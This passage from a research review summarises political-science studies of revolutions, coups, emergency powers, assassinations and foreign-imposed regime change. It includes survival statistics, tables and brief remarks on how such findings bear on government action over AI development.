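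Other revolutionaries moderated their programmes to avoid a war. The governments of Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau began radical reforms, then abandoned many of them when they met opposition. They provoked less resistance, but they also never united their leaders, built a loyal army or crushed their rivals. Bolivia's government fell to a coup after 12 years and Guinea-Bissau's to a military rebellion after 25. Algeria's regime has survived palace coups and a civil war. Levitsky and Way treat this path as a source of weakness, which it is for the rulers. It is fairly good news for anyone worried about governments that nobody can remove, because a revolution can stop short of producing one if its leaders compromise early.

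The chain is harder to test than the survival figures, because war followed all but three of the revolutions, leaving few cases for comparison. The researchers tested the claim about armies in six countries by comparing each with a weighted blend of similar countries that had no revolution. Cuba's army clearly outgrew its comparison group and Rwanda's did so slightly, but the armies of China, Iran, Cambodia and Nicaragua did not. The comparison is weak for China and Cambodia, because the blend matched them poorly even before their revolutions. Still, the results give little support to the idea that revolutions generally produce unusually large armies, though an army's loyalty may matter more than its size.

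A 2023 review that shares the book's title, *Revolution and Dictatorship*, raises a different problem, which is that communist rule may make a regime durable whether or not a revolution brought it about. Only six of the 20 regimes developed a united elite, a strong and loyal army, and a society without rival organisations. Five were communist beyond dispute (the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Albania), and many scholars would add the sixth, Angola. Levitsky and Way also excluded 13 regimes as foreign-controlled, among them communist governments in Eastern Europe that came to power without a revolution and still lasted for decades. Mozambique, Rwanda and Eritrea complicate the theory further, because their regimes have lasted without having all three strengths.

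Lachapelle and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. When they adjusted for communism, foreign-installed communist governments and regime type, revolutionary regimes still had less than a third of the usual risk of breakdown. Revolution itself therefore seems to help regimes last. The reviewer's objection is stronger against the explanation than against the survival figures, because a Leninist party can suppress its rivals without having fought a civil war.

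None of these regimes achieved complete lock-in. Leaders who remember the founding war die, and their successors are less willing to shoot at crowds. Soviet leaders had trouble getting their forces to suppress protests in the late 1980s, but their regime had lasted 74 years by the time it fell. Mexico's regime lasted 85 years, until its ruling party lost power in 2000.

### What a list of dictatorships leaves out

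The survival figures are very weak evidence of how many people a revolutionary government is likely to kill. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years and committed genocide, while Mexico's regime lasted more than twenty times as long.

These figures also can't show how often revolutions end in democracy. All 20 governments were authoritarian, but Levitsky and Way had drawn 18 of them from a list of autocracies and the other two from a list of autocratic leaders. A revolution that led straight to a democracy could not have appeared on either list, so even ten of them would have left the 71% unchanged.

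Levitsky and Way separately argue that such cases could hardly exist, because nobody can seize the property of powerful groups or stamp out a religion without more coercion than liberal democracy allows. This is plausible, but it follows partly from their definition, which requires a violent overthrow and an attempt to transform society by force. They add that a social revolution may help democracy much later by destroying the classes and institutions that stood in its way, as the sociologist Barrington Moore argued about France.

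### Mass killing under revolutionary leaders

Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, measured harm directly by examining when governments in 162 countries began a genocide or a "politicide", the mass killing of people for their political position, between 1955 and 2004. Kim took the list of revolutionary leaders from an earlier dataset by the political scientist Jeff Colgan. To qualify, a leader had to take power through armed force or mass demonstrations and then make dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, the official ideology or the relationship between state and religion. This definition is broader than Levitsky and Way's. It includes peaceful revolutions and, as worded, would also cover an officer who took power in a coup and then remade the country.

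The 85 revolutionary leaders account for 13% of the country-years in the data but 18 of the 41 mass killings. Richer, calmer countries have fewer revolutions and fewer mass killings, so Kim adjusted for income, civil and foreign war, recent political instability, the degree of democracy, ethnic divisions and the end of the Cold War. After these adjustments, the chance of a mass killing beginning in a given year was 1.3% under a revolutionary leader and 0.3% under other leaders. If those risks stayed constant, the chance of a mass killing beginning within twenty years would be about 23% and 6%. Most revolutionary leaders never commit mass killing, but the extra risk is nearly as large as what Kim found for countries in a civil war.

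Leaders who took power irregularly without trying to transform society, as in most coups, were not significantly more likely to begin a mass killing than leaders who took office by the normal rules. Among revolutionary leaders, Kim separated out those with an "exclusionary ideology", a belief system in which some overriding purpose justifies persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people, such as strict Marxism-Leninism or a doctrine of ethnic superiority. Their odds of beginning a mass killing were more than seven times those of leaders who took office normally. The other revolutionaries' odds were less than double, and the increase could have been due to chance. Leaders of violent revolutions appeared more likely to begin a mass killing than leaders of peaceful ones, but that difference could also have been due to chance.

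The adjusted risk was no higher in a leader's first five years than in most later periods, and it was still elevated for leaders who had ruled for ten to twenty-five years. This suggests that the chaos following a revolution does not fully explain the risk. Stalin's collectivisation of farming, which began more than a decade after the revolution, fits this pattern. The effect also did not depend on whether the country was at war. War may therefore matter more to how long revolutionary governments last than to why their leaders kill more often than others, although it raises the danger under any leader.

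The study includes only 41 mass killings, and missing data reduced these to 32 in the adjusted analysis. The result still held when Kim filled in the gaps statistically, and in all 2,048 combinations of control variables. Kim could not determine why revolutionary leaders are more dangerous. They may be more ideological, more used to violence or more willing to take risks, or they may simply command organisations capable of killing on that scale.

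*Genocidal Consolidation*, by van der Maat, attributes mass violence to rivalry within the ruling elite, rather than to ideology, when the victims lived in areas that the government already controlled securely. He notes that this was the case in roughly 40% of episodes, including those in Rwanda and Cambodia. Killing these people could not have been a way to starve out guerrillas. Some evidence from Cambodia counts against the theory, since the Khmer Rouge's foreign minister later admitted that the regime had made up the conspiracies it used to justify its purges. But a leader can invent a conspiracy to get rid of a real rival, so the admission doesn't rule the theory out. If van der Maat is right, a moderate ideology would offer less protection than Kim's figures suggest.

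### Armed and unarmed campaigns

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns. According to the Harvard Gazette, the data overturned Chenoweth's belief that violence worked better. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that sought to overthrow a national government or win territorial independence. The table gives the results for the 565 that had ended.

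| Result | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth attributes the higher success rate of unarmed movements mostly to their size. They attract more people from more parts of society, including some with relatives or colleagues in the army, business or the civil service. When enough soldiers refuse to shoot, as happened in Serbia in 2000, the government falls.

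Full success here means that the government fell, or the territory became independent, within a year of the campaign's peak, whether or not a better government followed. Egypt's 2011 uprising removed Hosni Mubarak, but the army took power two years later. Chenoweth reports that countries with nonviolent campaigns were more likely to consolidate democracy afterwards than countries that went through civil wars, and were more stable, with a better quality of life. However, wars destroy economies and leave armed men in charge, so part of the gap may come from the damage armed struggle does rather than from peaceful protest helping to create democracies.

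Unarmed campaigns aren't safe either. *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth 2018) found that governments intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of all uprisings with such far-reaching aims, counting violent and nonviolent ones together. These deaths occur before any new regime exists, so a study that starts when the winners take office would miss them.

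Peaceful protest may succeed more often because people choose it where the government is already weak or reluctant to shoot, and take up arms only against the worst regimes. Chenoweth answers that most governments do use force against unarmed movements, and that nonviolent campaigns remain far more likely to succeed after adjusting for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. Observers also tend to call a regime weak only after protesters have toppled it.

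This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't account for what organisers know and researchers can't measure, such as whether the generals privately dislike the president. The data also leave out campaigns that were stopped early. A protest that the police crush on its first day never becomes a mass campaign, so it isn't counted as a failure. Neither is an armed plot that the police break up early, and it is hard to say which omission distorts the comparison more. The two-to-one ratio is good evidence that violence has no general advantage, but it doesn't measure how much any particular movement would gain by putting down its weapons.

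Nonviolent and violent campaigns have both become less effective. In the 1990s, 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones have. Chenoweth attributes the decline mostly to the movements themselves. In the 1990s, the average campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements also rely too heavily on street demonstrations when strikes would do more damage.

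Other scholars give more weight to how governments respond. Thomson (2023), reviewing Mark Beissinger's book *The Revolutionary City*, points to China's paramilitary police, which expanded rapidly after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 and helped to quickly end the 2022 protests against COVID-19 restrictions. Both explanations could be true, since better policing could keep crowds small. If governments have learned to suppress protests more effectively, success rates from the 1990s are a poor guide to what an unarmed movement could achieve now.

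### Why urban uprisings leave freer but weaker governments

Beissinger, a political scientist at Princeton, assembled the dataset of 345 revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014. An episode is a mass siege of a government by its own people, who want to replace the regime and bring about substantial political or social change. Social revolutions make up less than a quarter of the total, according to Beissinger and Laczó's interview *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time* (2022). The most common kind today is what Beissinger calls the "urban civic" revolution, in which huge crowds fill a city centre to force out a corrupt and repressive government. Urban civic revolutions account for about two-fifths of episodes since 1985.

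Cities are dangerous for rebels because the police and army are close by, but rebels there can also threaten the government directly. Mao's Communists gave up that advantage when they moved to the countryside after the government had crushed them in the cities. As cities grew, rebels could rely on numbers instead of weapons. Three-quarters of revolutionary episodes in cities were armed before 1985, and three-quarters have been unarmed since then.

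A movement that fills a square within days has to accept almost anyone who wants the ruler gone. The 1986 uprising in the Philippines lasted four days, and Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 lasted about seventeen. Surveys from Ukraine, Egypt and Tunisia found that participants disagreed about politics more than people who stayed at home did. Most participants were only weakly committed to democratic values and had protested mainly because of corruption and the economy. Such a coalition can agree to remove a president but usually on little else, so its members begin to quarrel once they have won.

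The new government also inherits the old state. Lenin wanted to smash the existing state and build another, which took enormous violence. Urban civic revolutionaries keep the ministries, the police and the courts, so there is less killing and more opportunity to resist the new rulers. But they also keep the officials who took bribes. Beissinger found that corruption after these revolutions was almost the same as before. It was also almost the same as in countries where a similar uprising had failed, which suggests that winning made hardly any difference to corruption.

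Political freedom and accountability improved, but they remained below the average for electoral democracies over the past century and tended to decline again after the first few years. The governments were also less stable and shorter-lived than those that came out of social revolutions, which brought order and greater equality but also steep losses of freedom and more political killing. "Revolution does not make democracy," Beissinger and Laczó record him as saying; the outcome depends on what people do after the ruler has gone.

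The sociologist Sidney Tarrow doubts that the categories are so distinct. In *What's New in Revolutions?*, a largely admiring review of Beissinger's book, he notes that Tunisia's revolution began with economic grievances in the countryside and became an urban civic uprising only as it approached the capital. Mussolini's fascists drew their main force from the countryside of northern Italy but aimed to take over the government in Rome.

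The two types of revolution are also hard to compare because they happened in different circumstances. Most urban civic revolutions took place after the Cold War, in middle-income countries, when the United States was dominant and sometimes helped the protesters. Most social revolutions took place in poorer, agrarian societies during an earlier, more violent period. These circumstances probably explain some of the difference in freedom and killing, so a movement that copied the tactics of 1989 today could not count on the same results.

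## Statistical studies of coups and emergency powers

Officers and ministers who want to take over a state already run part of it, so they need less violence than revolutionaries do. A government that used force to stop AI development, or an AI company backed by a government, would start from a similar position. Kim's figures are fairly reassuring about mass killing after most coups, but they don't show whether people who take extra power give it back.

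### Whether coups against dictators lead to democracy

Before 1990, most officers who staged a successful coup kept power for a long time. *Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov, 2008) found that this changed when the Cold War ended, and that most coups between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years. The paper attributes the change to pressure from Western governments, which had begun to promote elections and could withhold aid. The countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold competitive elections after their coups.

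Elections after a coup can make the coup look more beneficial than it was. When soldiers overthrow a democracy, democracy often returns within a few years, but the country would have had elections anyway. Thyne and Powell therefore concentrated on dictatorships in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, using cases from 1950 to 2008. They argue that a coup against a dictator creates an opportunity for democracy. Even a failed attempt may help, because it warns the ruler that the army is turning against him, and he may allow some freedoms in order to negotiate a safe exit. They concede that a bad outcome is much more likely.

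In simple counts, 14% of successful coups against dictatorships between 1950 and 1989 led to democracy within two years, compared with 40% between 1990 and 2015. But the share that led to a new dictatorship fell only from 56% to 50%. Most of the gain for democracy came from a decline in coups that replaced one leader with another from the same regime.

Counts also can't show what would have happened without the coup. Military governments suffer more coups than other dictatorships and also give way to democracy more often, so some of these countries might have become democracies anyway. In 2016, a group of sceptical political scientists tried to remove this problem by comparing each of 285 dictatorships with itself, setting the years just after a coup against its other years. By this test, a successful coup raised the chance of a new dictatorship by 19 percentage points during the Cold War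 and 27 points afterwards, but had no statistically significant effect on the chance of democracy in either period.

Michael Miller, another political scientist, objected that this method discards the cases most favourable to coups. If a junta hands over to an elected government after a year, all its time in office falls just after a coup, leaving no other years for comparison. Sixteen short-lived dictatorships since 1990 drop out for this reason, and half of them gave way to democracy. Miller instead compared each country with itself across all its dictatorships, and found that coups since the Cold War made democracy more likely. The sceptics had already reported a similar result in an appendix. They replied that many of the sixteen dictatorships began when soldiers overthrew a democracy, so a later return to democracy is poor evidence that coups help.

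That leaves only four cases to account for the difference: Haiti, Guinea-Bissau, Niger and Egypt. Later coups ended all four resulting democracies, Haiti's after less than eight months and Niger's after twelve years. Four cases are too few to settle how often coups produce democracy, and the answer depends on a reasonable but debatable choice of method. The finding about new dictatorships is firmer because it holds under both methods.

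New dictatorships also tended to be more repressive than the ones they replaced. In Guinea, some people welcomed Captain Dadis Camara when he took power in December 2008, a day after the old dictator died. Nine months later, security forces killed more than 150 protesters. Since the Cold War, repression has fallen after coups that led to democracy. Counts of civilian deaths in the year before and the year after 49 coup attempts are less conclusive, since the number typically didn't change and fell after only one attempt.

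When coups did lead to democracy, people outside the junta seem to have played a part. In a study of more than 200 coups, *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization*, Chacha and Powell found that democracy was more likely to follow in countries that depended on trade. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) found the same for countries where many people had mobilised. Foreign buyers and crowds can both make it harder for officers to stay in power. But according to a 2016 article from Oxford University Press, foreign sponsors can protect a junta from such pressure, and holding elections is a weak test of democracy.

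### Coups that promise elections

Elections bring aid and recognition, so coup plotters have good reason to promise them. In 2016, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo introduced the term "promissory coup" for the overthrow of an elected government by people who say they are defending democracy and will soon restore it. By her count, these made up 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterwards. She concluded that the plotters seldom delivered the better democracy they had promised.

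Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in July 2013 and within days announced a timetable for a return to democracy. Less than a year later, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi won 97% of the vote in an election that none of the major opposition parties contested, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. The generals could disappoint Western donors because Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had pledged $12 billion shortly after the coup. Thailand's generals took power in 2014 and didn't hold an election for almost five years. By then they had written a constitution that let senators they chose help elect the prime minister, and the leader of the coup remained prime minister after the election.

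Officers who overthrow dictators make similar promises. After Zimbabwe's army forced out Robert Mugabe in 2017, his successor, Emmerson Mnangagwa, promised "free and fair" elections within four to five months. He held them somewhat late, soldiers shot protesters dead before the result was announced, and he won. The Monkey Cage's *It's been one year since Zimbabwe toppled Mugabe* (2018) still did not count the country as a democracy.

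The officers who seized power in Niger in February 2010 kept their promise to restore democracy. President Mamadou Tandja had won fair elections but then dissolved parliament and extended his term. The officers arrested him, named themselves the Supreme Council for the Restoration of Democracy and barred their members from running for office. A former opposition leader won free elections the following year. The council's promise was much like the Egyptian army's, so outsiders could have learned more from the ban on running, which made it harder for the officers to stay in power.

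### Democracies under emergency powers

An elected government can get many of a junta's powers legally by declaring a state of emergency, which usually lets it suspend some rights and bypass parliament. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their earlier estimate, in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), was 59%, after allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality.

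These are relative risks. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 3.5%. Most emergencies would still pass without serious damage.

Causation could also run the other way, because an aspiring autocrat may declare an emergency as part of a plan he would have pursued anyway. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups. But his government had already put military officers on trial and tightened its control over the courts and the press. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* finds that emergencies sped up the decline of democracy in Turkey, Hungary, Venezuela and India, and played a large part in its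 decline in South Korea. The countries studied were chosen from those where democracy had already declined, so the paper can show how leaders misuse emergencies but not how often they do.

Natural disasters offer a better test because politicians can't cause them to justify taking emergency powers. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over domestic, man-made events were. This suggests that much of the extra risk comes from the political conflict or the leader's motives, and less from the legal powers themselves. Another possible explanation is that everyone can see when a flood has ended, but a government can claim for years that conspirators are still at large. If this explanation is right, emergency powers against AI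 would be among the riskier kind, because the danger is hard to check.

Leaders may also help create emergencies. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* covers the emergency provisions of democracies since 1816 and concludes that strong powers give leaders an incentive to foment international conflict. To deal with reverse causation, it predicts the strength of those powers from how detailed a country's constitution is. This assumes that detail alone does not cause conflict, which is plausible but hard to check because countries with detailed constitutions may differ in other ways.

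### How the wording of a constitution matters

About nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) scores 351 constitutions from 0 to 1. Half the score measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, which depends on who decides, who must approve and which events qualify. The other half measures what powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, censoring the press or seizing property. Democratic constitutions are on average no stricter on paper than autocratic ones, with both groups averaging 0.31.

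Leaving emergency provisions out of a constitution would probably not reduce the number of declared emergencies. Countries without such provisions declare emergencies more often, usually under ordinary laws. Among countries that have them, rules that make it easier to declare an emergency lead to more declarations. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) suggests that these constitutional rules constrain even governments that came to power in a coup.

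Stronger emergency powers don't seem to save lives. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) examined natural disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. More people died where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the number of people affected. The main estimate implies about 16% more deaths for a typical difference in powers (one standard deviation). Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments used disasters to strengthen themselves instead of helping the victims.

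One of the study's checks weakens the case that emergency powers cause deaths in disasters. If using the powers killed people, the link between powers and deaths should have been stronger when a government had actually declared an emergency, but it was not measurably stronger. Countries whose constitutions grant broad emergency powers may instead be worse at rescue work in ways the data don't capture. The evidence still counts against the claim that governments need sweeping powers to save lives in a disaster.

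*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), which covers 850 emergencies, is the study most relevant to the fear of permanent rule. A fair share of countries quickly regained their earlier level of civil liberties. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power, and some countries may never have recovered.

### The COVID-19 emergencies

The pandemic gave almost every government the same reason to act at about the same time, which makes their choices easier to compare. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that governments were more likely to do so if their constitutions offered them more power. In the paper's own estimates, a declaration also became more likely as infections rose, so its conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant goes too far.

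Declaring an emergency also did not make a government more likely to arrest or obstruct journalists. Among autocracies, however, 52% of those whose constitutions offered many emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those whose constitutions offered few. Some governments avoided declaring an emergency. India's, for example, imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree without involving parliament. A count of declared emergencies therefore leaves out some of the most sweeping measures.

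Many emergencies ended as planned. Finland declared one in March 2020 and lifted it three months later. Spain's constitution limits a "state of alarm" to 15 days unless the lower house of parliament extends it. The house extended the 2020 state of alarm six times, and it expired in June. A year later, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that to confine people to their homes, the government should have used a different kind of emergency, which parliament must approve in advance.

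*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) made the surprising finding that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more common in democracies and where the rule of law was stronger. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, which identified 115 unlawful declarations among 853, had found them more common under autocratic governments. The Spanish case may help to explain the later finding. Countries with strict rules have more rules to break, and their courts are more likely to expose a breach. A government can therefore break the law in an emergency and still give up its powers on time.

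Hungary shows that end dates do little to limit emergency powers if the government can declare a new emergency as soon as one ends. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes how, on 30 March 2020, parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. His government ended that emergency in June and declared another in the autumn. It had already been using an emergency over migration since 2015, and it later added one over the war in Ukraine. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that these emergencies often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis.

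### Rome, Weimar and the problem of ending an emergency

The Roman Republic gave emergency powers to someone other than the officials who decided to use them. The senate would ask a consul, one of two heads of government elected each year, to name a dictator for a particular task, usually a war. By custom the consul chose somebody else. The dictator commanded the army and could overrule other officials, but he had to step down when he finished the task or after six months, whichever came first. Romans appointed dictators dozens of times over three centuries, and none of them is known to have used the office to become a permanent ruler.

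These limits stopped working once generals had armies loyal to them personally. After winning a civil war in 82 BC, Sulla revived the dictatorship without a time limit, though he later resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC.

Germany's constitution of 1919 let the same person declare an emergency and use the emergency powers. Under Article 48, the president could decide that public order was in danger, suspend seven basic rights and call in the army, with no time limit. The Reichstag, Germany's parliament, could cancel his measures by a simple majority, but Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag.

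Friedrich Ebert, the first president of the Weimar Republic, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, including against uprisings, and the republic survived. In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled a decree that imposed the government's budget. President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the decree. At the next election the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees. In February 1933, a month after Hitler became chancellor, Hindenburg used Article 48 to suspend civil liberties, and they remained suspended until 1945.

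Mass unemployment and a divided parliament would have strained any constitution, so Article 48 was not solely to blame. But it let chancellors govern without a majority, and it gave Hitler a legal way to arrest his opponents. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which allowed his cabinet to make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit, but the Reichstag renewed it in 1937, when only one party held seats.

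South Korea's parliament was in a much stronger position in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law and ordered soldiers to seize its building. He had no power to dissolve parliament, and the constitution required him to end martial law if a majority of its members demanded it. Crowds and parliamentary staff obstructed the soldiers, some of whom hesitated, and the members voted to end martial law that night. The rule was important, but it would not have worked if the soldiers had kept the members out.

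Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, drew on Rome, Weimar and the democracies of the two world wars in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He thought that democracies sometimes need emergency rule to survive, and proposed eleven criteria for it:

- **Beginning:** Emergency rule must be indispensable to preserving the constitutional order. Somebody other than the future holder of the powers must make the decision, and must provide for an end from the start.
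- **Conduct:** The government must act within the law, restrict rights no more than the crisis requires and make no permanent changes. It must include representatives of all groups that support the constitution, and it must remain answerable for everything it does.
- **Ending:** Somebody other than the holder of the powers must decide when to end them. They must not outlast the crisis, and the country must then return as nearly as possible to its former condition.

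Many constitutions fall short of these criteria. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, the head of state can declare an emergency under 81% of constitutions with emergency provisions, up from 59% in 1950. Only about 36% of constitutions set a time limit and require the legislature to approve any extension, though that is nearly double the 1979 share. *Permanent Emergency* likewise argues that constitutions cover declaring emergencies far more thoroughly than ending them.

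Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2004 that a state of emergency should become harder to renew the longer it lasts. The government could act alone for a week or two. After that, each renewal would need the votes of a larger share of parliament.

| Period | Support needed | Members out of 100 who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
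| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Each later renewal | 80% | 21 |

Under Ackerman's system, a governing party would soon need votes from its opponents, who have more reason to ask whether the danger is real. In Hungary, 137 of the 199 members of parliament voted for the emergency law of March 2020, which would have been enough for the first two stages but just short of the 70% needed for the third. But Orbán's coalition held two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution and abolish such a rule. Ackerman's system works only if changing the rule is harder than renewing the emergency.

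It also lets a small minority end measures against a danger that still exists. Ackerman had terrorist attacks in mind, where the need for extraordinary powers is usually greatest in the first weeks. Limits on AI development might have to last for decades, and a fifth of parliament could cancel them every two months under this rule. Ordinary laws or a treaty would suit them better but take longer to adopt.

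## Comparisons of preventive strikes, assassinations and imposed regime change

Researchers struggle to separate the effects of coups and emergencies from the conditions that led to them. The same problem arises with force from outside, because foreign states attack governments that already worry them, and assassins strike more often in wartime.

Two methods come closer to showing cause and effect. In a matched comparison, researchers pair each country that was attacked with others that were similar beforehand, for example in wealth or experience of elections, and compare what happened next. The result can be misleading if the countries differed in ways the researchers didn't match on. In a natural experiment, something close to chance decides which countries are affected, such as whether an assassin's bullet hits or misses. Even unmeasured differences between the countries should then balance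 out, but suitable cases are rare.

### Assassinations that succeeded or failed by luck

In November 1939, bad weather kept Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train. If he had stayed another 13 minutes, a bomb would probably have killed him. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, and killed bystanders instead.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) estimates the effects of assassinations by comparing what happened on average after national leaders were killed with what happened after near misses, adjusting for the type of weapon and the number of attempts that year. Jones and Olken searched newspapers for attempts between 1875 and 2004, leaving out coups and plots that the police uncovered in time. They found 298 attempts. In 251 of these, someone fired a gun, set off a bomb or used another weapon, and 59 leaders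 died. To check that luck decided which leaders died, Jones and Olken compared the two groups on eight features before the attack, including war, democracy and the leader's age. Only population differed significantly, and one such difference in eight comparisons is unsurprising.

When an assassination attempt killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year than when he survived. Over the next twenty years, the share of leadership changes that followed the rules was 19 points higher. The gain in democracy was still visible after ten years but had mostly faded after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no measurable effect on either outcome, presumably because elections and parliaments can replace a leader without changing the system.

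The war results separate countries by whether they were already fighting, not by type of government, so they can't show whether killing an autocrat is more dangerous than killing a democratic leader. New wars were no more likely after a leader was killed than after a near miss. In small conflicts, with between 25 and 999 battle deaths a year, the leader's death raised the chance of escalation by about 33 percentage points. In larger wars, it seemed to hasten the end, but the evidence for this is weak and disappears in the data since 1945.

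About three-quarters of serious assassination attempts fail, so anyone deciding whether to attempt one would also have to consider the effects of failure. Jones and Olken therefore compared successful and failed attempts separately with similar years in which nobody tried to kill the leader. The table gives their estimates for autocrats, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Leader killed | Leader survived | Average over all attempts |
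|---|---|---|---|
| Change to democracy by the next year | +13 | −1 | About +3 |
| Share of later changes of leader that were lawful | +16 to +21 | −6 to −7 | About 0 |

An autocrat who survives an attempt may tighten his control. Failed attempts are much more common than successful ones, so the small losses from failure nearly cancel the large gains from success. These estimates are the relevant ones for a plan that might fail, but they are less reliable than the comparison of hits with near misses because the timing of attempts isn't random.

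The study also provides little evidence about people who kill a ruler to take his place, because it leaves out coups. It measures what happens when a dictator suddenly disappears and his country has to find another leader.

### Governments imposed from abroad

A foreign state that removes a leader usually has a say in who comes next. *Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examined seventy such removals in the twentieth century and matched the countries with similar ones that had kept their governments. On average, the countries with imposed governments became little more democratic than the others. Whether the intervening state was a democracy made no difference, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

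Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, explains that in the full data of 6,618 observations, interventions that set up democratic institutions had a strong positive association with democracy. The association became much less certain once Downes and Monten used matching to compare similar cases. Some of the apparent success was therefore probably due to where interveners had tried to build democracy, although matching also leaves less data, which makes any effect harder to detect.

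Downes and Monten's policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, describes three circumstances in which intervention did better:

- The intervening state helped to build new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections.
- The country was already wealthy and fairly homogeneous, and had some experience of representative government.
- The intervention restored a democracy that an earlier conqueror had interrupted.

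Foreign powers that overthrew a government and tried to install a democracy seldom succeeded unless conditions in the country were already favourable. Japan and West Germany had industrial economies before the Allies occupied them in 1945, whereas the 2003 invasion of Iraq set off a war between Sunni and Shia communities. The cases of France, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1945 show that outsiders can restore a democracy, but not that they can create one. The governments of poor, weak states are the easiest to overthrow, but those states are the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

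Replacing only the leader had the worst record. American-backed coups brought the Shah to full power in Iran in 1953 and General Pinochet to power in Chile in 1973, and both men ruled as dictators. A leader installed by foreigners often has few supporters at home, so he would probably lose a free election.

This is compatible with Jones and Olken's finding that democracy became more likely after an autocrat died. They compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with near misses, and in most of their cases no foreign power was waiting to install a successor. A foreign state that removes a dictator and picks the next one may waste the chance for democracy that his death created.

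Peceny mainly objects that the definition of imposed regime change, which requires a foreign state to force out the sitting leader, leaves out many relevant cases. It excludes the Dayton Accords, which outside powers used to end the war in Bosnia, and El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pressed an ally to liberalise without deposing him. Counting these would make intervention look better. The definition also excludes failed attempts, such as American support for rebels in Angola, and counting those would make intervention look worse. Peceny thinks the result would probably still be close to zero with all these cases included, but nobody has shown this.

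Imposed regime change also makes civil war more likely, according to *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023), which covers two centuries of cases. The Cato Institute's announcement for a talk about the book gives two reasons. The defeated army may disintegrate, leaving armed men without pay or orders, and the new ruler answers to a foreign power, whose wishes may conflict with those of the population. Downes also found that, on average, imposed regime change did not reduce later conflict between the intervening state and its target.

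Downes reported in *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011) that more than 40% of countries with an imposed government had a civil war within ten years. This figure alone doesn't show how many of those wars the interventions caused, because some of the countries were already close to civil war. Some takeovers themselves involved killings. After Romanian troops ended Hungary's communist government in 1919, the next ruler, Miklós Horthy, carried out a "White Terror" that killed roughly 5,000 people.

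### Radical reform under French occupation

Outside force did not always leave countries worse off. After 1792, the armies of revolutionary France, and later Napoleon's, occupied much of western Germany and imposed many of France's own reforms. They introduced equality before the law, abolished serfdom and feudal dues, and broke up the guilds that controlled who could practise a trade. Most of southern and eastern Germany escaped occupation.

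*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) treated this as a natural experiment, because the French wanted defensible borders and the spread of their revolution, and could hardly have foreseen which regions would industrialise fifty years later. The study covers 19 German states and provinces. It measures prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000, since income figures for the period are scarce. The table compares places west of the river Elbe, where conditions were most alike.

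| Year | Share in towns, occupied | Share in towns, not occupied | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
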